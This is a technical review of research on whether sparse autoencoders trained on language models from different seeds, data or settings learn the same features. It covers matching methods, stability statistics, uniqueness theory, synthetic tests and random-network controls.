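Paulo and Belrose posted their paper in January 2025 and published it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. In their main experiment, they trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 features on Pythia 160M, a small open language model. The SAEs were trained on the output of the sixth feedforward block, one of the two blocks in the model's sixth layer. They all saw the same 8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the same order and differed only in their starting weights.

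Under the strict rule, a feature counts as shared only if the encoder and decoder matchings pair it with the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both. Two SAEs on Pythia shared 42% of their features. On Llama 3 8B, a Meta model about fifty times larger, two SAEs with 131,000 features shared 30%.

They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, for a total of nine. If every feature had the same 42% chance of turning up in any other run, only about 1% of features would be missing from all eight other runs, since $0.58^8 \approx 0.013$. The actual figure was about 35%. So the 42% is an average over features that differ widely, with some coming back in nearly every run and a large group almost never doing so. As the number of runs grew, the share of features found in only one of them fell slowly, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline significantly better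 than one that reaches zero. Extrapolating from nine runs is risky, but it looks as if some features would stay unmatched however many SAEs one trained.

Shared starting weights can hide this problem. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed. Other researchers had good results matching features between adjacent layers with these SAEs, and Paulo and Belrose think those results probably depended on the shared seed.

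### Features with good explanations and no partner

The low overlap would matter less if the unmatched features were all junk, so Paulo and Belrose tested how well the features could be explained. They had a larger language model write an explanation of each feature from 40 examples of text. They then gave the model the explanation and 200 new passages, half of which activated the feature, and asked it to pick out the ones that did. The average score was 0.72, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Features that appeared in more runs scored higher on average, but a significant fraction of those found in only one run also had high scores.

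One such feature activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865. Hungarian matching paired it with a feature in the other run that activated on characters inside longer words, and the cosine similarity between the two was 0.10. Another feature activated on definite articles and other common words in legal and formal writing, and its explanation scored 0.91. Its match, with a cosine similarity of 0.27, activated on punctuation and short connecting words. Paulo and Belrose picked these pairs for the contrast between the two scores, so the examples show that such features exist but not how common they are. A good explanation is also fairly weak evidence that the model uses a feature, since the partly random SAEs described earlier scored nearly as well as trained ones on automated interpretability.

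Rare features are the least likely to recur across runs. Song and colleagues grouped the matched pairs from their own TopK SAEs by how often both features activate. The mean cosine similarity was 0.51 for the rarest group, which activated at most about twice per million tokens, and 0.96 for the most frequent. Paulo and Belrose saw the same pattern at the extremes, but in between, many unmatched features activated more often than features that appeared in every run.

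Frequency is a poor guide to whether a particular feature will recur across runs. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three TopK SAEs at each of several settings on Pythia 70M, a smaller relative of the same model. They called a feature stable if both other runs contained a feature with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 to it, and unstable if neither did. Given one stable and one unstable feature, frequency alone ranked them correctly only 61% of the time. Closeness to the ten nearest neighbours in a feature's own dictionary ranked them correctly 82% of the time. Features with closer neighbours tended to be the stable ones. Lim and colleagues had expected the reverse, because every run should be forced to find isolated features.

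A feature in a crowded region could match a neighbour of its true counterpart, so Lim and colleagues checked whether matched features activate on the same tokens. The median correlation between their activations was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. Most of the matches in their SAEs were therefore real, even though a cosine of 0.7 is a loose criterion.

### Dictionary size, sparsity and training time

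Paulo and Belrose varied three SAE settings one at a time on Pythia. Agreement fell with larger dictionaries and with larger $k$, the number of features that can be active at once, and rose with longer training. They also plotted the average cosine after matching, which follows the same three trends, so the trends don't depend on the 0.7 threshold.

Lim and colleagues found much the same on Pythia 70M with 8,192 features. After a billion tokens, 64% of features were stable at $k = 64$ and 56% at $k = 128$. At $k = 256$ only 3% were stable, but nearly four fifths of the features were dead or almost never active. Of the rest, about 16% were stable, still far below the other settings. Longer training greatly increased stability. At $k = 64$, the stable share rose from 15% after 50 million tokens to 76% after a billion, excluding features that came back in only one of the two other runs or hardly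 ever activated.

Jedryszek and Crook found much lower agreement on the same layer of the same model. They trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 features, using the default settings of a standard benchmark, and compared three seeds. Fewer than 10% of features had a decoder match above 0.7, and under 2% were shared in the strict sense. The larger dictionary should lower agreement somewhat, but doubling the number of features seems unlikely to reduce it from 64% to less than 10%. Dead features don't explain the gap either, at least at $k = 40$, where all 16,384 were live. The most likely cause is the training recipe, and probably the length of training in particular. Both results are for TopK SAEs on Pythia 70M, so that description alone doesn't determine the level of agreement.

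Dead features can distort the figure in the other direction. When Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on large weights, the strictly shared fraction rose to about 35% of live features. But at $k = 40$ only about 1,700 of the 16,384 features were still live, so the shared features would make up less than 4% of the dictionary.

The effect of model size is harder to isolate. *FaithfulSAE* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) trained pairs of TopK SAEs on five models and counted features whose decoder cosine was at least 0.7 after Hungarian matching. The share was 52–54% for GPT-2 small, 55–58% for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, about 20% for one with 3 billion and 9–11% for one with 8 billion. The 9–11% is far below the 30% that Paulo and Belrose found, even though this criterion ignores the encoder and is therefore easier to meet. But the SAEs on the 8-billion-parameter model were trained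 on only 150 million tokens. Larger models have wider activations and usually get larger dictionaries, which take longer to train, so the decline may be partly due to training that stopped too early.

### When the dictionary is unique

Song and colleagues start with a theoretical argument that sparsity could make a dictionary unique even when it has more features than dimensions. Many combinations of features in such a dictionary add up to the same vector, but most of them aren't allowed if only a few features may be active at once. The common argument that such a dictionary can't be unique overlooks this constraint.

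The key requirement is the spark condition. A dictionary satisfies it at sparsity $k$ if two different combinations of at most $k$ features never produce the same vector. Equivalently, every set of $2k$ features is linearly independent. To see why, suppose some set of $2k$ features is dependent, so that a weighted sum of them is zero. Moving half of the terms to the other side gives two different combinations of at most $k$ features that produce the same vector.

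The uniqueness theorem, which they adapt from earlier work on dictionary learning, concerns two dictionaries of $d$ features each. Both must satisfy the spark condition, and both must reconstruct the same data exactly with at most $k$ active features per example. Then there is a set of

$$n = k\binom{d}{k}^2$$

examples such that, if the data include them, the two dictionaries must be identical up to the order and scaling of their features.

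A trained SAE doesn't automatically satisfy the spark condition, but Song and colleagues prove that a TopK SAE does under two further assumptions. Its reconstruction error on the training data must be zero, and every possible combination of at most $k$ activations must occur as the code of some training example. Because reconstruction is perfect, decoding any such code gives back the example it came from, and encoding that example gives back the code. The encoder therefore undoes the decoder on every sparse code, so no two of these codes can decode to the same vector.

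These assumptions are far from real training. Activations can take any strength, so no finite dataset contains every possible code, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that diverse data can only approximate that coverage. Real SAEs also leave some error. The TopK SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues trained on GPT-2 with $k = 64$ left about 11% of the variance unexplained. For 16,384 features and $k = 20$, the theorem's number of examples is roughly $10^{133}$, while the SAEs with those settings were trained on 500 million tokens. Far fewer examples may be enough in practice, because the theorem gives a sufficient number, not a minimum.

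The theorem also applies only to dictionaries that fit perfectly, and training may never find one. In their preprint, Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between seeds to the training problem's many local optima, where an SAE can get stuck. Two runs can therefore learn different dictionaries even if a single best one exists. So the theorem refutes the claim that large dictionaries can never be unique, but it can't be used to predict how closely SAEs trained on a language model will agree.

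The theorem does suggest one limit on $k$. Pythia 70M has 512-dimensional activations, so no more than 512 features can be linearly independent, and the spark condition can't hold above $k = 256$. Lim and colleagues saw agreement collapse at $k = 256$. The match may be a coincidence, since many of the features at that setting were dead and the theorem doesn't predict a gradual decline below the limit.

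### Tests with known features

On synthetic data, researchers can compare an SAE with the true features. Song and colleagues did this in the test described earlier, which had 16 features in 8 dimensions, with three active at a time. TopK SAEs with the right $k$ recovered the features almost perfectly (0.97), while standard SAEs, which make activations sparse by penalizing their sum (L1), scored close to chance (0.63). SAEs trained from five seeds agreed with each other about as well as they agreed with the true features, which is the main argument for using PW-MCC when the true features are unknown.

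That test gave the SAE exactly as many features as the data had. With 160 features for data built from 80, the TopK SAEs still matched the true features at 0.95, but the runs matched each other at only 0.77. Several learned features can be good versions of the same true feature, and each run learns a different selection of them. The scoring also adds to the gap, because the comparison with the true features uses only the best 80 of the 160 learned features, while the comparison between runs uses all 160.

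With only 80 features for 800 true ones, the scores fell to 0.75 and 0.60. Song and colleagues used 20-dimensional activations in closely related runs. The best match among 80 random directions in 20 dimensions has an average similarity of about 0.56, and one-to-one matching would lower this a little. If the activations here also had 20 dimensions, a score of 0.60 shows very little agreement.

Nobody knows how many features a language model has, so it's unclear which of these cases applies. Song and colleagues argue that several can apply to the same SAE. In their simulations, the SAE gave common groups of features more than their share of the dictionary, so it could have too many features for common concepts and too few for rare ones. This would explain why rare features are the least reproducible.

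They also tested incorrect values of $k$. Recovery of the true features was best at the correct value and suffered more when $k$ was too small than when it was too large, so they recommend erring slightly on the high side. This advice is difficult to rely on because the test had eight active features in eight dimensions.

 Almost any eight directions in that space can reconstruct every point exactly, so the spark condition fails and sparsity hardly constrains the solution.

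### A mean of 0.80 on language models

For their main result, Song and colleagues trained seven kinds of SAE on Pythia 160M's residual stream, the running total that every block of the model reads from and adds to. Each kind had 16,384 features and was trained on 500 million tokens with three seeds. TopK SAEs reached a PW-MCC of 0.82 and standard ones 0.47. On Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 features, the scores were 0.79 and 0.57.

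The matches appear meaningful. For Pythia, the team had a language model explain both features in a pair and rate the similarity of the explanations from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3, while pairs near 0.1 averaged 1.7.

The authors searched over settings and chose those with the highest PW-MCC, so these scores show how much agreement tuning can achieve. That was their aim, but a researcher who tunes for reconstruction should expect less agreement. The best TopK setting on Pythia was $k = 20$, the smallest value in the search.

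### How much of the conflict is real

In the four-feature example, the mean similarity was 0.75 but only 25% of features passed the 0.7 threshold, so a mean similarity of 0.80 doesn't imply that 80% of features are shared.

The published figures allow a rough conversion between the two measures. In Song and colleagues' results on Pythia, about 83% of the matched pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.58, and the mean of 0.82 requires at least 53% of all pairs to be above 0.7. The share with a decoder match was therefore between 53% and 83%, compared with 42% under Paulo and Belrose's stricter rule.

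The Paulo and Belrose preprint gives an average similarity of 0.72 for features whose encoder and decoder matchings agree and 0.33 for the others. The 42% of features that are shared have matchings that agree by definition, so at least 42% of features belong to the first group. The mean similarity across all features must therefore lie between 0.49 and 0.72. Even 0.72 is well below 0.82, so using the same score narrows the gap but does not close it.

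| TopK SAEs | Features | Agreement between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia 160M, feedforward output | 32,768 | 42% strictly shared |
| Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 8B, feedforward output | 131,000 | 30% strictly shared |
| Song and colleagues, Pythia 160M, residual stream | 16,384 | mean cosine 0.82 |
| Song and colleagues, Gemma-2-2B, residual stream | 65,536 | mean cosine 0.79 |
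| Lim and colleagues, Pythia 70M, residual stream, $k = 64$ | 8,192 | 64% with a decoder match in both other runs |
| Jedryszek and Crook, Pythia 70M, residual stream | 16,384 | under 10% with a decoder match, under 2% strictly shared |

The two Pythia 160M experiments used different activations. Paulo and Belrose also used a dictionary twice as large, which lowers agreement, and didn't choose their settings to maximise agreement. However, they trained their SAEs on sixteen times as many tokens, which should have raised it. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time to explain the difference between the two results. The 30% for Llama is even harder to compare, because Song and colleagues tested no model of that size.

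The 30% figure came from TopK SAEs, so a difference between standard and TopK SAEs doesn't explain the gap between the two results. Song and colleagues mistakenly cite the 30% as a result for standard SAEs, which would fit their argument that TopK solves the problem.

### Is TopK or ReLU/L1 steadier?

The two papers also differ on which kind of SAE is more reproducible, and later work hasn't settled the question. Standard SAEs, called ReLU/L1 SAEs below, pass each activation through a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and are trained with the L1 penalty.

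One of the earliest comparisons, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), found that ReLU/L1 SAEs trained on GPT-2 small with two different seeds learned similar features. Paulo and Belrose cite this work and a paper by Leask and colleagues as having found that seeds shared over 90% of features. They suggest that their own results differ because the earlier work used smaller dictionaries and the ReLU architecture. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the dictionaries in Braun and colleagues started with 46,080 features, and about 26,000 were still live in the one they examined most closely.

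Braun and colleagues also trained SAEs only to preserve the model's output, without requiring them to reconstruct the activations. Those SAEs learned quite different features with each seed. Adding a requirement to reconstruct the activations of later layers made the features similar across seeds again. Many different dictionaries can apparently produce the same output, so agreement between seeds depends on the training objective as well as the architecture.

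Paulo and Belrose compared the architectures on GPT-2 and found that TopK SAEs depended more on the seed, even with the same number of active features. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same on GPT-2 with many more runs, at every cosine threshold they tried. Their ReLU/L1 SAEs reconstructed the activations less well at a given sparsity, which could have made the comparison unfair, but the difference remained when reconstruction was about equal. In a ReLU/L1 SAE that explained 86% of the variance, 0.6% of features almost never reappeared in other runs, compared with 5.3% in a TopK SAE that explained the same share. The ReLU/L1 SAE used nearly three times as many active features.

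However, TopK scored higher in Song and colleagues' synthetic tests and on Pythia and Gemma, where the gaps were 0.35 and 0.22. Their theory gives a reason to expect this. An L1 penalty shrinks activations below their true values, so ReLU/L1 SAEs can't reach the perfect reconstruction that the theorem requires, while TopK SAEs can come closer.

Dead features may explain much of the disagreement. Song and colleagues report that their ReLU/L1 SAEs had more of them than their TopK SAEs. PW-MCC averages over the whole dictionary, including dead features, each of which gets a more or less random partner with a cosine of around 0.15. An SAE with reproducible live features could therefore get a low score. For illustration, if half of a dictionary were dead and the live half matched at 0.80, the mean would be about 0.48, close to the 0.47 that the ReLU/L1 SAEs scored on Pythia.

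The search over settings may also have put ReLU/L1 at a disadvantage. Its best penalty on Pythia was the largest one tried, so a stronger penalty might have done better. This can't explain the whole difference, because on Gemma the best penalty was in the middle of the range and TopK still did clearly better. The recipes also differ in that Song and colleagues let the length of the decoder vectors vary and included it in the penalty, whereas Braun and colleagues fixed it at one.

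All of the direct evidence for ReLU/L1 comes from GPT-2, and all of the evidence for TopK comes from Pythia, Gemma and synthetic data, so the ranking could depend on the model. JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate activation threshold for each feature, scored 0.49 on Pythia and 0.74 on Gemma in the same paper, so changing the model can change an architecture's score substantially. Training ReLU/L1 and TopK SAEs on both GPT-2 and Pythia, with matched sparsity and separate scores for live features, would do much to settle the question.

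### New data instead of a new seed

Most of these experiments keep the data and its order fixed. Lim and colleagues note that a shared order probably makes seeds easier to match, so the figures may overstate how well two fully independent runs would agree.

Changing the training text lowers agreement more than changing the seed does. On GPT-2 small, two TopK SAEs with 12,288 features that differ only in their seed share about 55% of their features. That is the noise floor for this comparison. When the SAEs start from the same seed but train on different text, the share falls to about 29% for the Pile and RedPajama, two broad text collections, and to 6% for RedPajama and TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic stories. Each figure comes from a single pair of SAEs, so small differences between the figures are weak evidence.

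Some of this disagreement is informative. An SAE can only learn features that its training text activates, so a dictionary trained on children's stories should lack features for legal citations. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* compared SAEs trained on chat data and on web text for Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. The chat-data SAEs better reconstructed the direction associated with refusing a request, and were better for finding features that steer refusals. A researcher could train the web-text SAE with ten seeds, get excellent agreement, and still have a poor dictionary for studying refusal.

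The training text can also change how well seeds agree. Cho and colleagues suspected that SAEs become unstable when the text is unlike anything the model learned from. For Pythia 2.8B, two seeds shared 29% of features when the SAEs were trained on text the model had generated, but only 13% when they were trained on FLAN, a collection of instructions and answers. For Pythia 1.4B, the figures were 71% and 61%. But two other instruction datasets gave almost exactly the same agreement as self-generated text on the 1.4B model, and ordinary web text usually gave slightly higher agreement than self-generated text on other models. Cho and colleagues suggest that web text is diverse enough to cover what those models know. The drop on FLAN is probably real, but each dataset had only two seeds, so the differences of one or two percentage points between web text and self-generated text could easily be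 noise.

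## Ninety-six autoencoders on one GPT-2 layer: which features come back

Comparing two dictionaries can't distinguish a feature that returns in half of all runs from one that always returns. Gerasimov and colleagues therefore trained 96 TopK SAEs on a single layer of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Each SAE had 16,384 features, kept 64 active per token, and trained on a billion tokens of web text. All of them were trained on the same activations in the same order, so they differed only in their starting weights.

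### Estimating how often a feature returns

One run serves as the anchor. For each of its features, the team counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a feature with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. If the runs are independent, the count $X_i$ for feature $i$ follows a binomial distribution, and the share of runs with a match estimates the reappearance probability $p_i$:

$$X_i \sim \text{Binomial}(95,\, p_i), \qquad \hat p_i = \frac{X_i}{95}$$

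The standard error of $p_i$ is $\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)/95}$, which is at most about 0.05. A feature with no match in any of the other 95 runs could still have a true probability of up to about 3%. With only three runs, the estimate would be much less precise. A feature with a true probability of 0.75 would appear in both of the other runs 56% of the time and in neither 6% of the time.

The average reappearance probability was about 0.75, so a typical run contained a match for about three quarters of the anchor's features. Paulo and Belrose's figure was 30%, but they used a stricter test. The probability varied widely between features. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if its estimated probability is at least 0.95 (a match in 91 or more of the 95 runs) and unstable if it is at most 0.05 (a match in four or fewer). About 52% of features were stable and 10% were unstable. If every feature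 had a probability of 0.75, essentially none would fall into either group.

The remaining 38% of the dictionary falls in between, so "stable" and "unstable" describe the two ends of a range. These percentages are a little uncertain, because another table in the same paper gives 45% stable and 8% unstable for what appears to be the same setting.

Matching on decoder directions alone does not check whether features activate together. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that two features can have identical decoder directions and never activate together, or orthogonal directions and always activate together, even when both SAEs reconstruct perfectly. These are worst cases, and in the SAEs of Lim and colleagues, matched features usually did activate on the same tokens. One-to-one matching also gave almost the same set of matches as letting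 several features share a partner, with an overlap of 0.98.

### What the two groups respond to

Stable features activated on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%. Gerasimov and colleagues also used entropy to measure how varied the tokens were for each feature. Both groups contained narrow and broad features. The unstable ones ranged from punctuation and formatting to short fragments of words, while the stable ones ranged from single words to concepts that many different words can express.

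A language model wrote and scored explanations of the features, much as in Paulo and Belrose's study, and the results showed the same split. Perfect scores were 4.5 times as common among stable features. Typical explanations of unstable features were "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words" and words ending in "-el". Stable features had explanations such as reflexive pronouns, or the phrase "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. Among features with reasonably accurate explanations, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of explanations for unstable features and 11% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% for unstable features and 32% for stable ones.

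The difference is large enough that a model can learn to spot it from the explanations alone. GPT-5 read 100 labelled explanations, without being told what the labels meant, and then sorted another 100 with 88% accuracy. The comparison of explanations didn't control for how often features activate, so it doesn't show that surface-level features are unstable because of what they represent. A feature for one word fragment also activates rarely, which could explain its instability.

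### Removing features from the reconstruction

To find out how much each group matters, the team set randomly chosen features to zero and measured the effect on the reconstruction. They removed $N$ stable features in one condition and $4N$ unstable ones in the other, because unstable features activate less often. By the averages above, the factor of four overcompensates, since $4 \times 0.18\% = 0.72\%$, compared with 0.44% for a stable feature. The unstable group therefore lost more activations in total, which should have made it look more important.

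The unstable features still looked much less important than the stable ones. Removing $4N$ unstable features barely changed the explained variance, while removing $N$ stable ones lowered it substantially. When the team replaced GPT-2's own activations with these damaged reconstructions, the model's next-token prediction also suffered much more without the stable features. The team ran this test both with and without rescaling each reconstruction to its original length. The rescaling was meant to rule out the possibility that the model was only reacting to shorter vectors.

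Part of this result follows from the SAE training objective, which rewards reconstructing as much of the variance as possible. This pushes every run strongly toward the features that contribute most to reconstruction, but only weakly toward the same small features. Lim and colleagues found a matching pattern in a different model, Pythia 70M, where how much a feature contributed to reconstruction when active was, on its own, a good predictor of whether it would return.

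### Other kinds of SAE, layers and models

The next table compares kinds of SAE on the same GPT-2 layer, each with 16,384 features. BatchTopK applies the limit on active features to a whole batch, so some tokens can use more than others. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to reconstruct well at several sparsity levels.

| SAE type | Active features per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
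|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU/L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU/L1 | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 48 | 88.2% | 8.0% | 56.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 29 | 84.1% | 4.9% | 62.4% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
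| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

Among the TopK SAEs, better reconstruction came with more instability. But a JumpReLU SAE explained as much variance as the best TopK SAE with a third as many unstable features, though it used 93 active features instead of 80. Stability therefore depends on the type of SAE as well as on how well it reconstructs.

The unstable share of features also varied widely across models and layers, so the 10% in the main experiment applies only to that layer of that model. With 16,384 features, the share fell from 22% in layer 4 of GPT-2 to 3% in layer 10, and it was only 0.5% in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B. The highest share was 47%, for a dictionary of 65,536 features on layer 7 of Pythia 160M. But quadrupling the dictionary size in layer 4 of GPT-2 cut the unstable share from 22% to 9%, so larger dictionaries weren't always less stable.

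### Longer training and more data

Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether features are unstable because training stopped too early, by training SAEs on 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share dropped quickly at first, then levelled off at about 8%, or roughly 1,300 features. The stable share was still rising at 10 billion tokens, but more and more slowly. So longer training mostly moves features from the middle of the stability range to the top, while some seem to remain at the bottom. The true unstable share may be higher than 8%, because the runs shared the same data order.

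Ghosh and colleagues' small-data SAEs reconstructed well but shared few features with the full-data SAE, and they found the same gap on other measures and models. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, they scored how well the model still predicted text from reconstructed activations, where 1 means no damage. The SAE trained on 500 million tokens beat the one trained on 5 million by only 0.007, and it was no better at concentrating a known concept in a single feature. But agreement with the 500-million-token SAE kept growing with the amount of training data. Between 5 million and 50 million tokens, the strictly matched share rose from 1% to 18% on Qwen3-8B, from 2% to 15% on Pythia 160M, and from 28% to 47% for ReLU SAEs on Gemma.

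These figures lack a noise floor because the study compares each small-data SAE with a single 500-million-token reference and doesn't measure how well two 500-million-token runs with different seeds would agree. If two such runs shared only 35% of their features, then 29% at 50 million tokens would be close to the highest agreement one could expect. The SAEs also seem to have started from the same weights. In two of the paper's three example pairs, the matched feature has the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the starting weights were different. Shared starting weights could explain why, at 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder matchings gave the same partner for 67% of BatchTopK features on Gemma, although only 2% were similar enough to count as shared.

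### A subspace that recurs when its features don't

If an unstable feature is missing from another run, the other run may have nothing in that part of activation space, or it may cover the same part with different features. The second of these happened with the three rotated features in the earlier four-feature example. Gerasimov and colleagues looked for the same pattern in GPT-2.

They first asked how many dimensions the unstable features occupy. Stack their decoder vectors into a matrix and compute its singular values $\sigma_k$, which measure how much the vectors extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. With $q_k = \sigma_k / \sum_j \sigma_j$, the effective rank is

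$$\text{ER} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k q_k \log q_k\Big)$$

This measure equals $n$ if the vectors extend equally along $n$ directions and not at all along the rest. For equal numbers of features from each group, it was 59–65% of the full 768 dimensions for unstable features and about 80% for stable ones. The unstable features thus occupy a smaller space, though it still has 450 to 500 dimensions.

The second step checks whether that space is the same in every run. Let $X_s$ hold the unstable decoder vectors of run $s$, and let $P_a(r)$ project onto the $r$ main directions of the unstable features in run $a$. The share of run $s$'s features that run $a$'s directions capture is

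$$\text{EV}^{(a \to s)}(r) = \frac{\|P_a(r)\,X_s\|_F^2}{\|X_s\|_F^2}$$

In the four-feature example, this value is 1 for the three rotated features when $r = 3$. On average across pairs of GPT-2 runs, the directions from one run captured the unstable features of the other nearly as well as the other run's own directions did.

High values alone would be weak evidence, because the chance level is already 59% for $r = 450$. In a more specific test, the team trained a linear classifier to pick out the unstable features of one run from their decoder vectors, then applied it to other runs. Its F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) on those runs was about 0.7, almost as high as on the run it was trained on. Calling every feature unstable would score about 0.2. Unstable features therefore lie in a recognisable region that is largely the same in every run.

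Runs can easily disagree within such a region. Each run has about 1,600 unstable features. If two runs each placed that many directions at random in the same 500 dimensions, a typical feature's best match would have a cosine of only about 0.15, so hardly any features would pass the 0.7 threshold.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves a similar result for linear autoencoders, which have no sparsity. All the best solutions for a given sample use the same subspace, and the training procedure determines which basis describes it. The paper predicts that in SAEs, too, seeds and regularization will affect agreement on single directions more than agreement on subspaces.

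### A synthetic model with a known answer

To check that a shared subspace could cause this kind of instability, Gerasimov and colleagues built data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty were generic directions, which they call full-rank. The other 20 all lay in one two-dimensional plane. In matrix form, the dictionary is

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} D \\ UV \end{pmatrix}$$

where $D$ holds the 80 full-rank features, the two rows of $V$ span the plane, and each row of $U$ gives one of the 20 features as a mixture of those two rows. Each data point was the sum of eight features. The team then trained TopK SAEs on the data from several seeds.

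The SAEs recovered the 80 full-rank features almost perfectly, and these reappeared in nearly every run. The features in the plane reappeared with probability about 0.25 and matched the true directions poorly. Yet the part of each dictionary devoted to them was lower-dimensional than the rest, and its subspace was more similar across runs than expected by chance.

Rotation within the plane can't fully explain this, even here. Two random directions in a plane have a cosine of at least 0.7 a quarter of the time. If another run had 20 random directions in the same plane, at least one would be that close to a given feature more than 99% of the time, so nearly every feature would reappear. In fact, features reappear with a probability of only 0.25, which suggests that they point partly out of the plane or that each run places very few distinct directions in it.

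SAE training also fails to pin down the plane's 20 feature directions, even though the information is in the data. In about a third of the data points, exactly one of the eight features comes from the plane. If an SAE has found the full-rank features, subtracting them leaves that one true feature. The team did this for points where a single unstable feature was active, grouped the results into 20 clusters and replaced the unstable features with the cluster centres. The match with the true features improved substantially. The procedure requires knowing how many features lie in the plane, and it didn't improve reconstruction, so the team presents it only as a diagnostic.

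The synthetic model shows that features confined to a small shared subspace can be unstable while everything else is stable. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't establish that unstable features in language models arise the same way. A plane in 32 dimensions is also very different from a region of 450 to 500 dimensions in 768. Some of GPT-2's unstable features could have another cause, such as a rare pattern that only some runs learn.

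### The most important features can be the least stable

One direction in real models behaves much like the plane. A few tokens produce enormous activations, so most of the variance in a middle layer can lie along a single direction, the first principal component. In GPT-2, 97% of the variance does. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that a TopK SAE can reconstruct this component from one feature aligned with it, or from many partly aligned features whose other parts cancel out. TopK limits how many features are active but not how large their activations are, so it does not push the SAE toward the one-feature solution. Each run ends up with its own set of partly aligned features, typically about 65 in GPT-2.

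Removing one of these features does a lot of damage, but mostly by upsetting the cancellation, so the result only seems to contradict the masking experiment. Delisle and Tan ranked GPT-2 features by how much the model's predictions worsened without each one. Of the top 50, 47 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. In the four models they tested, removing only the part of a feature that lies outside the dominant direction caused 88–100% of the damage.

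Both results can be right. The partly aligned features make up about 1% of a dictionary, and Delisle and Tan also found that more important features were slightly more reproducible overall, with rank correlations of 0.11 to 0.19. Gerasimov and colleagues drew their features at random, so they measured typical unstable features rather than the most damaging ones. They also trained on far more data, and they rescaled the activations before training, which may have made the dominant direction less of a problem. They didn't check their 96 dictionaries for partly aligned features.

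This is a risk in practice because researchers often select features from the top of an importance ranking. A simple remedy is to leave out any feature whose squared cosine with the dominant direction is at least 0.01. In the affected models, runs then shared 77.5–96% of the new top 50. Adding an L1 penalty to TopK training had a similar effect on GPT-2, raising the shared portion of the top 50 from 6% to 95% with almost no change in reconstruction. The penalty discourages large activations that cancel each other, which probably explains some of the stability of ReLU/L1 SAEs.

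### SAEs on a network that has learned nothing

A feature that looks meaningful might reflect the structure of text or the network's design instead of anything the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, particularly with larger models, automatic explanations of the features scored about as well as those for the trained models. An earlier test by Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference between trained and random one-layer models.

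Random networks can produce explainable features because they still treat the same word in much the same way each time. When Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a token a fresh random embedding, the explanation scores dropped nearly to chance. Features from the random networks tended to activate on one or a few tokens, which makes them easy to describe. In trained models, features became less tied to single tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues stress that SAEs may still capture a great deal from trained models, but argue that a high average explanation score isn't evidence that they do.

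Gerasimov and colleagues repeated this control with stability as the measure. When they trained SAEs with the same settings on a randomly initialized GPT-2, the stable group collapsed and most features were unstable. The contrast with the trained GPT-2 held over a wide range of cosine thresholds. Explanations of the random model's features could still score highly, so the failure was visible in stability but not in the explanation scores.

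They call this a dead-salmon control, after a brain-imaging study that found apparent activity in a dead fish. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a more formal version, in which researchers apply a method to many randomized networks and check whether the result on the real network is extreme by comparison. A single random GPT-2 provides only one comparison, too few for such a test. The reason for the collapse is also unclear. If SAEs on a random network mainly learn features for single tokens, then 16,384 features are too few for GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and each run may simply cover a different selection. A larger dictionary might then look more stable even though the network had learned nothing.

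*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* partly randomized the SAE instead of the model. Its partly random SAEs scored close to trained ones on many measures, but they would almost certainly fail a stability test. Their decoder directions stay near independent random starting points, so they have almost no chance of reaching a cosine of 0.7 between runs.

### Pooling features from several runs

If some features return in nearly every run, a researcher with several runs can keep those and drop the rest. An earlier method, which Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025) describe in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, keeps every feature. It averages the reconstructions of several SAEs that differ only in their starting weights. They prove that this is equivalent to one large SAE containing all the features, with each activation divided by the number of runs. On three language models, the ensemble reconstructed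 activations better than a single SAE of the same total size and agreed better across repetitions. Some of that agreement comes simply from combining runs, since a feature with a 30% chance of appearing in any one run has a 94% chance of appearing in at least one of eight.

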